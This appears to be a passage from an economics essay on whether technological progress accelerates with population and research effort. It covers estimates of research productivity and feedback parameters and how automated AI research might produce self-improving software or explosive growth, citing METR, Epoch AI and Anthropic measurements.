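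Technologies such as printing and email are therefore part of the feedback in which technological progress speeds up further progress, while reforms such as the penny post are at least partly a separate cause. Neither fits the idea that population growth alone drives the acceleration.

### Why there is no series for connected population

To test these explanations over thousands of years, researchers would need to know how many people could learn from one another at each date. Even for well-studied periods, the records are too incomplete for this. Dittmar could find the number of working presses for only a few cities, and he found no good count of pamphlets. Data on travel times were so scarce that he used straight-line distances from Mainz instead.

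Four centuries later, the records were still incomplete. Hanlon and colleagues found no full record of how many letters went between each pair of towns before the penny post, so they estimated the pattern from one week's letters to London in 1838. The total number of letters also doesn't show how many people could use the information. A third of men and half of women in Britain couldn't read and write in 1840, but people who received no letters could still learn what was in them if someone read them aloud or copied their contents.

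Even with better records, it would be unclear how to add different kinds of contact together, because a bookkeeping manual, a visit from a skilled metalworker and a hundred family letters have very different effects on invention. Aneja and Xu, in *Strengthening State Capacity*, used the volume of mail and newspapers to measure the flow of information in American cities between 1875 and 1905. This works for comparing cities in one country over thirty years, but there is no obvious way to extend it to societies without newspapers or a postal service.

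If researchers instead chose weights to make the connected population match the pace of invention, the match would not be evidence for their explanation, because they would have calculated the missing factor from the result they wanted to explain. Jones did this with the rewards to inventors.

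## Has progress per person sped up since industrialisation?

In the nineteenth century, output in the industrialising countries began to grow much faster than their populations. From then on, researchers can therefore measure technology without inferring it from population size, and check whether the same number of people now produces more progress than before.

### Growth in the leading economies

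Income per person in the most advanced countries once grew far more slowly than it does now. Romer, in *Speeding-up and Missed Opportunities*, became convinced of this by the calculation described earlier, which shows that if income had grown by 2% a year since the year 1000, people then would have had too little to live on. Historical estimates for the United States and twelve Western European countries suggest that income per person has risen about 64-fold since 1000, an average of 0.4% a year. If it has grown by 2% a year since 1870, it must have grown by less than 0.2% a year on average between 1000 and 1870.

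Romer adds that the rate of technological progress must have risen. If it had stayed constant, faster population growth on a fixed amount of land should have slowed the growth of income per person, but the two growth rates rose together.

Income growth per person in the leading economy then stopped speeding up. Jones estimates that American income per person has grown around 2% a year for the past 150 years. Over that time, world population rose from an average of 1.4 billion in the late nineteenth century to more than 8 billion. If Americans can use ideas from anywhere, the relevant population is the world's, and annual income growth per billion people has fallen from about 1.5% to 0.25%. The fall is smaller if we count only people in rich countries, whose numbers have grown more slowly.

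World figures look different. In Kremer's production formula, with land's share at one-third, technology's growth rate equals output growth minus two-thirds of population growth. Applying this to De Long's figures gives the following rates.

| Period | Technology growth per year | Technology growth per year for each billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1500–1750 | 0.17% | 0.31% |
| 1750–1850 | 0.34% | 0.37% |
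| 1850–1900 | 1.1% | 0.80% |
| 1900–1950 | 1.3% | 0.67% |
| 1950–2000 | 2.7% | 0.65% |

By this measure, growth per person-year roughly doubled as industry spread, then gradually declined. With world output growing by about 3% a year since 2000, the latest figure would be about 0.3%. The formula leaves out machinery and overstates the importance of land in an industrial economy. If land's share were zero, the last three figures in the table would still decline gently, from 0.65% to 0.53% to 0.50%.

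World figures also include growth from the spread of existing technology. When a country builds its first railways, world output rises even though nobody has invented anything. This is why growth per person-year held up much better for the world than for the United States between 1870 and 2000. US figures are therefore the better guide to invention.

### Dividing by research effort

Few people do research, so economists also compare progress with the work that goes into it. They usually measure modern technology by total factor productivity (TFP), the output growth left after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital. Crawford's *It’s far too early to call “peak ideas”* describes the first such calculation, by the economist Robert Solow. Between 1909 and 1949, American output per worker more than doubled while capital per worker rose by only about 30%, so TFP almost doubled. TFP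 also includes the effects of better management and any errors in the other figures.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017, final version 2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. To estimate the number of researchers in the American economy, they divide investment in "intellectual property products" by the average earnings of highly educated men. This investment is mostly in research and development (R&D), but it also includes software, books, music and films. The result is the number of researchers the money could have paid for, with less talented people counting for less because they earn less.

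Research effort measured this way has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year. TFP growth has fallen by a little under half, so research productivity is down by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year. Most of the decline comes from the rise in effort.

An economy-wide figure could be misleading if researchers were as productive as ever on each product but had more products to work on, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at individual fields. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a pattern called Moore's law. That growth has been steady at 35% a year, but by 2014 sustaining it took 18 times as much research as in 1971. Research productivity also declined for crop yields, by about 5% a year, and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of the companies they studied.

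The estimated fall in research productivity for chips depends on whose research is counted. The most cautious measure gives an 8-fold fall, a broad one 26-fold, and Intel's research alone 347-fold. Intel's figure mostly reflects the growth of a new company, which did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. The blog Nintil raises the possibility that some companies, particularly Intel, got worse at research, but the main estimate covers 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers.

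### What should we expect from more researchers?

Some critics accept these numbers but reject the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises output by a fixed percentage, and concede that a more accurate title for their paper would have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

The Roots of Progress' *Exponential growth is the baseline* repeats an objection by the blogger Scott Alexander. If American growth had risen in proportion to the number of researchers since 1930, the economy would now be growing by 50% a year and the average income would be $50 million. Alexander concludes that we should always have expected exponentially growing effort to produce steady progress. The Roots of Progress adds that no start-up calculates its percentage growth per employee and worries when it falls.

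This is a fair complaint about the word "harder", but it doesn't support the idea that each researcher raises technology by a constant percentage. Romer's 1990 model, in which φ is 1, predicts the absurd income, and this is evidence against the model. The objection does show that research productivity can fall without causing stagnation. The Roots of Progress points out that research productivity was already falling in the early twentieth century, when growth was at its fastest.

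Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes a similar point about chips. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling adds 32 million times as much density as the first did, so it is hardly surprising that it takes 25 times as many researchers. On those figures, each researcher now adds more than a million times as many transistors as in the early 1970s, but increases density by a much smaller percentage.

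In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tried to count ideas separately from growth. They linked patents to census records for all American firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. R&D spending roughly tripled, and patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D also rose. So did breakthrough patents and citations from other firms. When a firm increased its R&D by 10%, its patents rose by about 2.6% at the start of the period and 4.8% at the end.

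Older studies may have found a decline in patents per dollar because they looked at companies listed on the stock market, which hold a shrinking share of all patents. Fort and colleagues also find a decline among these companies.

Fort and colleagues find that firms whose stock of patents grows faster still have faster growth in sales per worker, and that this link has not weakened. This is evidence against the concern that patents might have become easier to get or less valuable. But a patent can help a firm by taking customers from its rivals, which adds nothing to the economy's total output. The growth in sales per worker that firms' own patents don't explain has fallen, and one possible reason the researchers give is that firms now gain less from other firms' ideas. If technology is measured by how much people can produce, a steady supply of patents with less growth from each is still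 a slowdown per unit of effort.

### Constant amounts instead of constant percentages

In *Additive Growth* (2022), the economist Thomas Philippon questions whether productivity ever grew exponentially. He argues that American total factor productivity (TFP) has increased by about the same amount each year since the 1930s. If its level in 1947 is set to 1, TFP rises by about 0.0245 a year. That was growth of 2.5% at first, but only about 1.2% after 40 years, because TFP had doubled.

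Philippon fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to American productivity from 1947 to 1983 and used each to predict 1984–2019. The straight line came close, while the exponential ended far too high. On this account, the slowdown in American productivity growth that has long puzzled economists is a slowdown only relative to the constant percentage growth they mistakenly expected.

*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) repeated the test with a statistical method that updates the weight on each model as new data arrive. (This is Callum Jones, not the Charles Jones of semi-endogenous theory.) The additive model's weight started at 10%, stayed near there until about the 1970s, then rose to almost 100% by 2022. The additive model also made smaller ten-year forecast errors in 22 of 23 countries.

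Income per person can keep rising by growing amounts even if TFP doesn't, because firms with better technology invest in more equipment. But the growth rate of income per person should still eventually fall towards zero.

However, the straight line fits only within certain periods. With the 1890 level set to 1, Philippon's figures show American TFP rising by 0.017 a year between 1890 and 1933. Extending that line backwards gives zero TFP in 1831, so growth must have been slower before 1890, much as in Romer's calculation. Philippon also finds earlier jumps in the annual gain in Britain, around 1650 and 1830. As a share of the level at the time, the annual gain was 0.35% after 1650, 0.82% after 1830 and 3.3% after 1930. Growth was therefore additive between the jumps but faster than exponential over the centuries.

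He links the jumps to technologies with many uses, such as electricity. That is plausible, but three breaks are too few to show what causes them. A series of straight lines can also approximate almost any curve if it has enough breaks.

The comparison also depends on how the models treat random fluctuations. The exponential model assumes shocks of a constant percentage, whereas the additive one assumes shocks of a constant size. American productivity growth was much more volatile in percentage terms before the Second World War, which favours the additive model whatever the trend. But the additive model still did better when Callum Jones and colleagues let volatility change and when they compared only the central forecasts, so volatility isn't the whole explanation. They tested only two shapes, however, and accept that they couldn't reject a curve that bends upward more gently than an exponential.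 Fort and colleagues suggest that the rising response of patents to R&D counts against additive growth in ideas, though this evidence is indirect because a patent doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in productivity.

Philippon also imagines that the productivity boom of the 1930s had happened twenty years earlier. If growth were exponential, American output today would be about twice as high, which he finds wildly implausible. If growth were additive, output would be about 15% higher. This is a good argument against a φ of exactly 1, because a head start keeps its full proportional advantage only in that case. If φ is a little below 1, the advantage slowly fades, so the example doesn't show that growth is additive.

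### What the figures imply for φ

These results can be turned into estimates of φ, the strength of feedback from existing technology to discovery. If λ is 1 and technology grows steadily, the general equation for invention gives:

φ = 1 − (growth rate of research input) / (growth rate of technology)

American research effort grew by 4.3% a year and TFP by about 1.45%, which makes φ about −2. This agrees with Charles Jones's earlier rough estimate. Other choices give different answers.

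| Measure of technology | Assumption | φ |
|---|---|---|
| American TFP | λ = 1 | −2.0 |
| American TFP | λ = 0.75, because researchers duplicate some work | −1.2 |
| American TFP, including the extra capital it leads to | λ = 1 | −1.1 |
| Transistors per chip | λ = 1 | 0.8 |
| Usefulness of a chip, if it rises with the square root of its transistors | λ = 1 | 0.6 |

Research productivity fell for both chips and the whole economy, but it fell far more per doubling for the economy. Each doubling of transistors took about 14% more research effort than the last, whereas each doubling of total factor productivity (TFP) takes eight times as much as the last if φ is −2.

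Additive growth doesn't solve the puzzle of falling research productivity. Callum Jones and colleagues infer a φ close to zero, which would be right if research effort were constant, since the same effort would then add the same amount every year. But research effort rose 23-fold. On Philippon's figures, TFP rose about 3.4-fold between 1933 and 2007, so keeping the annual gains constant despite the extra effort would require a φ of about −2.6. Both papers acknowledge that the puzzle remains.

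The estimates depend on poor data about past research. Callum Jones and colleagues note that R&D spending covers only part of the work of innovation, and that data from before the Second World War are usually missing. If the figures for the 1930s missed half of all research and today's miss none, φ would be about −1.3 instead of −2.

No such correction raises φ to 1. If research input has grown, extra research has some effect and growth has not risen, then φ must be below 1 unless something else made research less productive. Fort and colleagues mention regulation, market structure and institutions as factors that may have slowed growth. For φ to have been 1 throughout, with λ also at 1, such influences would have had to make research 41 times less productive.

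### Single technologies that did accelerate

Some individual technologies have improved faster than exponentially. In *Superexponential long-term trends in information technology* (2011), Béla Nagy and colleagues studied six measures of how well machines store, transmit and process information, five of them going back to the nineteenth century. They rejected a constant exponential rate for all six, and doubling times had been getting shorter.

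Records of the price of artificial light go back much further. In the economist William Nordhaus's figures, the price fell by about 0.06% a year between 1750 BC and the early 1800s, by 2.3% a year in the nineteenth century and by 6.3% a year in the twentieth. The average world population was about 1.2 billion in the nineteenth century and 3.1 billion in the twentieth, so the price fell by about 2% a year for each billion people in both centuries. Population growth can therefore account for the speed-up between those two centuries, but the jump from 0.06% to 2.3% still needs an explanation.

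Progress can also be measured against cumulative production instead of population. In 1936, the engineer T. P. Wright noticed that aeroplanes became cheaper to make as manufacturers gained experience, a relationship now known as an experience curve. Suppose a product's cost falls by 20% every time the total number ever made doubles. The cost falls exponentially over time if each doubling takes ten years, and superexponentially if the doublings take ten years, then five, then two and a half. In both cases each doubling lowers the cost by the same 20%, so a plot of cost against cumulative production shows no acceleration.

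How much of the acceleration in information technology would disappear in this way depends on how fast production grew, and nobody has good production figures for most nineteenth-century devices. Even a perfect fit between costs and production would not show which caused the other, because growing production can lower costs, but falling costs can also increase production by leading people to buy more.

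These series also can't stand in for technology as a whole, because researchers tend to pick technologies that improved dramatically. The Roots of Progress argues that individual technologies usually follow an S-curve, fast at first and then levelling off, and that many S-curves can add up to steady exponential growth. Energy use per person, for example, rose exponentially for about two centuries and then flattened around 1970.

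### Did slower population growth end the acceleration?

World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since roughly halved. World output growth peaked in the same decade, and AI Impacts finds that growth over the past half-century has been far below the long-run trend. In a 2019 essay, *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*, Alexander argued that the slowdown in population growth caused the slowdown in output growth. For thousands of years, extra output had fed extra people, who then made more discoveries. Once families stopped growing with their incomes, more output no longer meant more inventors. The Roots of Progress calls this interesting but is undecided, because the analysis takes a lot of "stepping back and squinting".

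The argument works only if φ is below 1. In Kremer's simplest model, where φ is 1, technology's growth rate depends on the size of the population, not on how fast it is growing. World population rose from 3 billion in 1960 to more than 8 billion, so technology should now be improving over two and a half times as fast. With a φ above 1, it should have sped up even more. Technological growth has not sped up by even the smaller amount. If φ is below 1, slower population growth does eventually mean slower technological growth, as Alexander supposed.

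Income per person in the United States, the leading economy, had already been growing at a steady rate for ninety years by 1960, so a change in the 1960s can't explain why it stopped accelerating. World output kept accelerating for longer because population growth was still rising and more countries were industrialising.

The spread of industry can by itself make world growth speed up and then slow down. Suppose leading countries grow by 2% a year and produce a tenth of world output, while the rest don't grow at all. World output then grows by 0.2% a year. As the other countries industrialise, that rate can rise tenfold without any change in the leading countries. It can exceed 2% for a time, because countries that start behind can copy what already exists, and then fall as they catch up. Romer notes that some poor countries grew by more than 6% a year between 1960 and 1981.

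Philippon's figures show this happening in rich countries too. With the American level in 1947 set to 1, TFP rose by 0.037 a year in the euro area, 0.029 in Japan and 0.023 in the United States between 1947 and 1990. After 1990 it rose by 0.016 a year in the euro area, 0.012 in Japan and 0.027 in the United States. The end of catch-up growth can explain why the euro area and Japan slowed to the American pace, but not why they fell below it.

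Other changes may have hidden the effect of slower population growth. American research effort grew by 4.3% a year, far faster than population, because a rising share of people and money went into research. Schooling also improved. Philippon also cites an estimate that 20 to 40% of the growth in American output per worker over about sixty years came from better use of talent, as women and black men entered professions that had largely excluded them. None of these changes can continue for ever. If 0.5% of people did research today and their number grew by 4.3% a year in a constant population, everyone would be a researcher in about 120 years.

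The slowdown would also take time to appear. If φ is −2, λ is 1 and growth in research input suddenly drops from 4.3% to 1% a year, technology's growth rate would fall from 1.4% to about 0.8% after thirty years, and eventually approach 0.3%. The period since the 1960s is therefore good evidence against a φ of 1 or more, but it can't show how much of the slowdown came from population.

### If population shrinks

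In many countries, women now have too few children to keep the population from falling. Charles Jones has worked out that, under semi-endogenous theory, if this happened to the whole world, living standards would level off while the population gradually disappeared.

This is because a population of 8 billion that shrinks by 0.5% a year will live no more than 1,600 billion person-years from now on, however long the decline lasts. Technology can improve only as much as people can improve it in those person-years. The table is based on a λ of 1, a constant share of people doing research, and technology that initially grows by 1% a year.

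| φ | Final level of technology, compared with today |
|---|---|
| −2 | 1.9 times |
| 0 | 3 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times |
| 1 | 7.4 times |
| 2 | Infinite after about 140 years |

Technology reaches a ceiling even if every person-year raises it by the same percentage, as in the row where φ is 1. There is no ceiling in the last row because existing technology speeds up further progress enough to outweigh the loss of researchers, but modern estimates of φ are far from that value. A larger share of people in research would raise the ceiling but not remove it. Crawford suggests that cheaper childcare, longer fertility and a change in attitudes to parenthood might together raise birth rates again, though he doubts that any one of them would be enough.

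## What does each answer imply when AI systems do research?

If φ is below 1, as the modern record suggests, steady technological progress needs a growing research input. As long as only people do research, progress should slow once their number stops growing. But in the theory, machines that could do research would also count as research input, and people could build more of them as output grew.

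### Restoring the loop

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson writes that the loop between ideas, output and population ended around 1880, when people in advanced economies began to have fewer children. AI systems that could replace people in both research and production would restore the loop. New ideas would raise output, some of that output would be spent on more AI systems, and those systems would find more ideas.

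Growth then accelerates under the same condition as in a Malthusian economy, φ + λθ above 1, with machines in place of people. θ was 3 under the cube rule. More generally, it is 1 divided by the share of output that comes from inputs nobody can increase, such as land. If that share were 5%, θ would be 20, and φ + λθ would be 18 even with φ at −2 and λ at 1, the rough values for the modern American economy. Each doubling of technology would still make the next one take eight times as much research, but output would eventually support more than eight times as many machines.

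If growing research input drives progress, technology could accelerate again even though ideas get harder to find. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds that standard research-based growth models usually produce explosive growth once people can increase the supply of labour by reinvesting output.

The result depends on how much the machines can do. If half of output still came from work that only people could do, and the number of people stayed constant, θ would be at most 2. With the same φ and λ, φ + λθ would then be 0 or less, and technology's growth rate would fall.

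If φ is above 1, technology accelerates whether or not machines do research. The feedback and population readings therefore make similar predictions if machines do nearly everything. Their predictions differ if people keep doing the research, because progress would then speed up if technology drives itself but slow down if it depends on the number of researchers.

### Software that improves itself

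Another loop could work faster because it needs no new factories. Better software lets the same computer chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones.

Let A now be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets from a given amount of computing power, and let C be the amount of computing power. If AI systems do all the research, research input is C × A. Putting this into the general equation for invention gives:

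dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^φ

Dividing by A gives software's growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(φ + λ − 1)

With computing power fixed, software's growth rate rises as software improves only if φ + λ is above 1. This is the Malthusian condition with θ = 1, because doubling software quality doubles the research the chips can do. The table shows how long software's first three doublings would take if φ were 0.5 and the first doubling took a year.

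| λ | φ + λ | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 12 months | 9.7 months | 7.9 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 12 months | 14.8 months | 18.2 months |

In the first row, each doubling of software raises its growth rate by 23%, and the formula reaches infinity after 64 months. In the last row, each doubling lowers the growth rate by 19%. AI systems do all the research in both cases, so automating research is not enough to make progress accelerate indefinitely.

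Now suppose that computing power grows at a constant rate c. If φ + λ is below 1, software's growth rate settles where the extra computing power just offsets the growing difficulty of research:

growth rate of A = λc / (1 − φ − λ)

With the values in the last row, software would eventually grow two-thirds as fast as computing power. If computing power doubled every 12 months, software would double every 18 months. If φ + λ is exactly 1, growing computing power makes software accelerate, though without reaching infinity in finite time. If φ + λ is above 1, software would accelerate even with fixed computing power, and growing computing power makes it accelerate faster.

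These formulas assume that AI researchers need chips only to think. But they also need them to test ideas, often by training trial models, and better software may not supply the computing power for that. Suppose thinking and experiments matter equally, so that research input is the square root of their product. Doubling the quality of software then raises research input by only 41%, and progress accelerates only if φ + λ/2 is above 1. In the first row of the table, the sum falls from 1.3 to 0.9, so each doubling takes 7% more time than the last instead of 19% less.

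Companies may also have to train each new model from scratch. If that always took at least some minimum time, software progress could accelerate for a while, but Ord's argument about rounds of improvement implies that software could not become infinitely good by a finite date.

### Where software stands relative to the threshold

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses the same equation, with β in place of 1 − φ, so λ must exceed β for growth to accelerate. In its worked example, λ exceeds β by 0.39, and software has to double about 8.5 times, a roughly 370-fold improvement, before its growth rate rises tenfold.

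How long this would take depends on how fast software is improving at the start. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses standard tests of AI systems to estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of given ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, software efficiency doubles every 4.6 months. If the first doubling took that long, the growth rate would rise tenfold in about 18 months. At a constant pace, the same improvement in software would take 39 months.

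Nobody has a reliable estimate of λ and φ for AI research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses software in general as the best available substitute. It concludes that the returns to software research may be high enough for hyperbolic growth, but that the evidence isn't conclusive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves it to later work to estimate its condition for self-sustaining acceleration and to measure the returns to research when growth isn't steady. The lack of that measurement is a serious gap because most estimates of φ come from periods of steady growth, and a sudden tenfold rise in research input might have quite different effects.

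### How plausible is explosive growth?

Davidson's report defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year. It weighs the steady 2% growth of income per person in the leading economies against the long acceleration of world output. In the series Roodman used for his model, world output growth first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took 6,400 years and the next about 500, so simply extending the trend would predict 30% within decades.

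Davidson gives more weight to the steady modern record when forecasting the near future, and increasing weight to the long record for later dates. He concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is also plausible if population growth slows.

Experts on the economy have been much more sceptical. In the survey Davidson cites, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100, and their mean forecast was 2.1%. Davidson points out that the survey reminded them of twentieth-century growth but didn't mention the longer record or AI. The experts also rated their own expertise at only about 6 out of 10. These are reasons to give the survey less weight, but the experts' forecast matches the best data.

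Growth of 3% was also unprecedented until about 1900, which weakens the objection that 30% growth would be unprecedented. A more serious problem is that a few tasks that are hard to automate could hold up everything else. Suppose developing a drug takes six years of design and analysis and four years of trials on patients. If AI reduced the six years to zero, development would still take four years, so it would be only two and a half times as fast.

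In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. By their estimate, human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast. They expect this progress even though they accept that slow or expensive experiments will limit some fields, such as drug development and particle physics. They expect faster gains in mathematics and computer science, where researchers can make progress by reasoning or simulation.

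Fast growth in AI research effort adds little to the total at first. Suppose AI systems do 1% as much research as people, and their effort grows tenfold each year while human effort stays constant. Total research effort would grow by 9% in the first year, 82% in the second and 450% in the third. This resembles Hanson's account of how farming and industry took over. The acceleration doesn't require AI to improve itself, because companies could produce the same increase by running ten times as many chips each year.

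Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model what would happen if companies could no longer expand computing power so quickly. They assume that investment in computing power also improves algorithms, so a slowdown in that investment holds back software as well as hardware. They also assume that software alone can't accelerate progress, so the model can't show that such acceleration is impossible. But it does account for the steady rates at which computing power and AI abilities have both grown.

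### What the recent trends measure

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rates them by the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would take. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on a set of mostly software tasks. That is very fast, but growth with a constant doubling time is exponential, not faster than exponential. METR's original chart had a doubling time of four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The change is small, and METR had meanwhile added longer and more open-ended tasks.

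The same update included tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AI systems remain weak at choosing what to investigate, people will still have to do an important part of research, and the formulas for full automation won't apply.

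*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in the abilities of Anthropic's Claude models to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than outsiders had usually estimated. Further software progress may still depend on more chips, because finding the algorithms behind these models may have taken many experiments that used a lot of computing power. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

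Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year, based on models from 2023 to 2025. An older estimate, for 2012 to 2023, was threefold a year. Together they imply that the time software takes to double in efficiency fell from about eight months to between two and three. But the older estimate covers only the first stage of training, while the newer one includes later stages and follows the models that reached each level of ability with the least computing power. These differences in method could account for much of the apparent acceleration.

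Measures applied consistently over time give better evidence of acceleration. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as in the two years before. The change coincided with the arrival of models that work through a problem in steps, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* adds that the measures showing acceleration mostly concern programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. A new method that works especially well in those fields could have caused a one-time increase in the pace, even if AI contributed little to its own development.

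*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week investigation in 2026 into the cause of a later acceleration at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. Faster growth in training computing power didn't explain the speed-up, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

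Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR saw nothing that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

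### What to divide the progress by

The acceleration is clearest in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four. Annualized, that rate is more than sixty times the earlier average. Ranking by mentions also avoids the main weakness of the milestone lists, whose compilers chose the entries themselves.

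The count can't continue at the present rate for long, because the list would run out in little more than a year. But the number of mathematicians has grown far too little to explain the jump. Dividing the count by that number, as Huebner divided inventions by population, would leave nearly all of the jump.

That division leaves out the AI systems that now do much of the work. In October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that each result took an average of about three hours of the computing power behind an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription, costing very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If the failed attempts took equally long, the model used about 32 hours for each problem with a result. That estimate still excludes the cost of developing the model.

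Those hours are not comparable with a mathematician's hours. If we converted them by what the AI system achieves, counting a proof that would have taken a person a year as a year of research, progress per unit of research input would be constant by definition. Technology per head is always 1 for the same reason when population is the measure of technology. A useful conversion has to be based on some other comparison, such as how well people and AI systems do on a separate set of research tasks.

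In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much extra research labour would explain Anthropic's doubled pace. A model's abilities depend on both training compute and algorithms, so if only algorithmic progress sped up, it must have become two to three times as fast. Finding algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and only labour increased, labour must have risen by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra puts the necessary increase at perhaps ten times by now. The human workforce had kept growing at about its old rate.

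Progress per human researcher at the company therefore rose sharply that year, as the feedback reading would suggest. But if research labour there rose tenfold over the same year while progress only doubled, progress per unit of labour fell by 80%, which fits the view that proportional progress gets harder.

However, Cotra calculated the tenfold increase by assuming that extra labour has diminishing returns, so the 80% figure, which comes from dividing by that increase, is not independent evidence of falling returns. The only separate support is that Anthropic's staff informally report working about 12 times as fast with the company's internal models. People can easily misjudge how much faster they work, and the whole research programme may not speed up as much as their own tasks do.

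### Larger input or stronger feedback?

After METR's assessment, Davidson (2026) returned to the question in *Updates from METR report*, which divides the loop into three steps. Better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now considers the first step much stronger than he had thought. The second also looks stronger, because progress roughly doubled without a shortage of computing power, although one could appear later. The third looks only a little stronger.

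Davidson concludes that the evidence favours future acceleration but says it "could go either way". Cotra is more alarmed, and calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to AI far beyond human ability within a year. They mostly agree about the present. Her extrapolation depends on the feedback loop continuing to strengthen, while Davidson thinks the loop could weaken once computing power becomes scarce.

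So far, a temporary acceleration would look much like a lasting one. As AI systems take over more of the research, progress speeds up even if φ + λ is below 1, but this source of acceleration ends once they do all of it. World output growth rose in a similar way as more countries industrialised, then fell as they caught up. Davidson thinks full automation would make AI progress two or three times as fast even if progress didn't keep accelerating. METR has already measured a speed-up of about that size.

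Researchers need a record of research input to tell these possibilities apart. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of a company's research is done by AI and how the company divides its computing power between uses. Anthropic estimates, using ratings by its models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. This share doesn't show how much the total amount of research grew. The total grew by about a third if people did as much research as before, but it may not have grown at all if Claude only took over work they would have done.

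A more useful record would give, for each month, the hours people spent on research, the work AI systems did and the computing power used for experiments. It would also show why the AI work increased. Suppose it rose eightfold because a company used twice as many chips and its new models did four times as much work on each chip. The fourfold increase is technological progress contributing to further progress, while the doubling is extra input that the company bought. With several such records from companies that expanded at different rates, economists could begin to estimate λ and φ for AI research.

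Companies could also directly test the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. They could give one research group last year's models and another the newest ones, with the same number of people and chips, and compare how much progress each group makes. If AI systems eventually did nearly all the research, a company could hold its computing power constant and see whether each doubling of software efficiency took more or less time than the one before.
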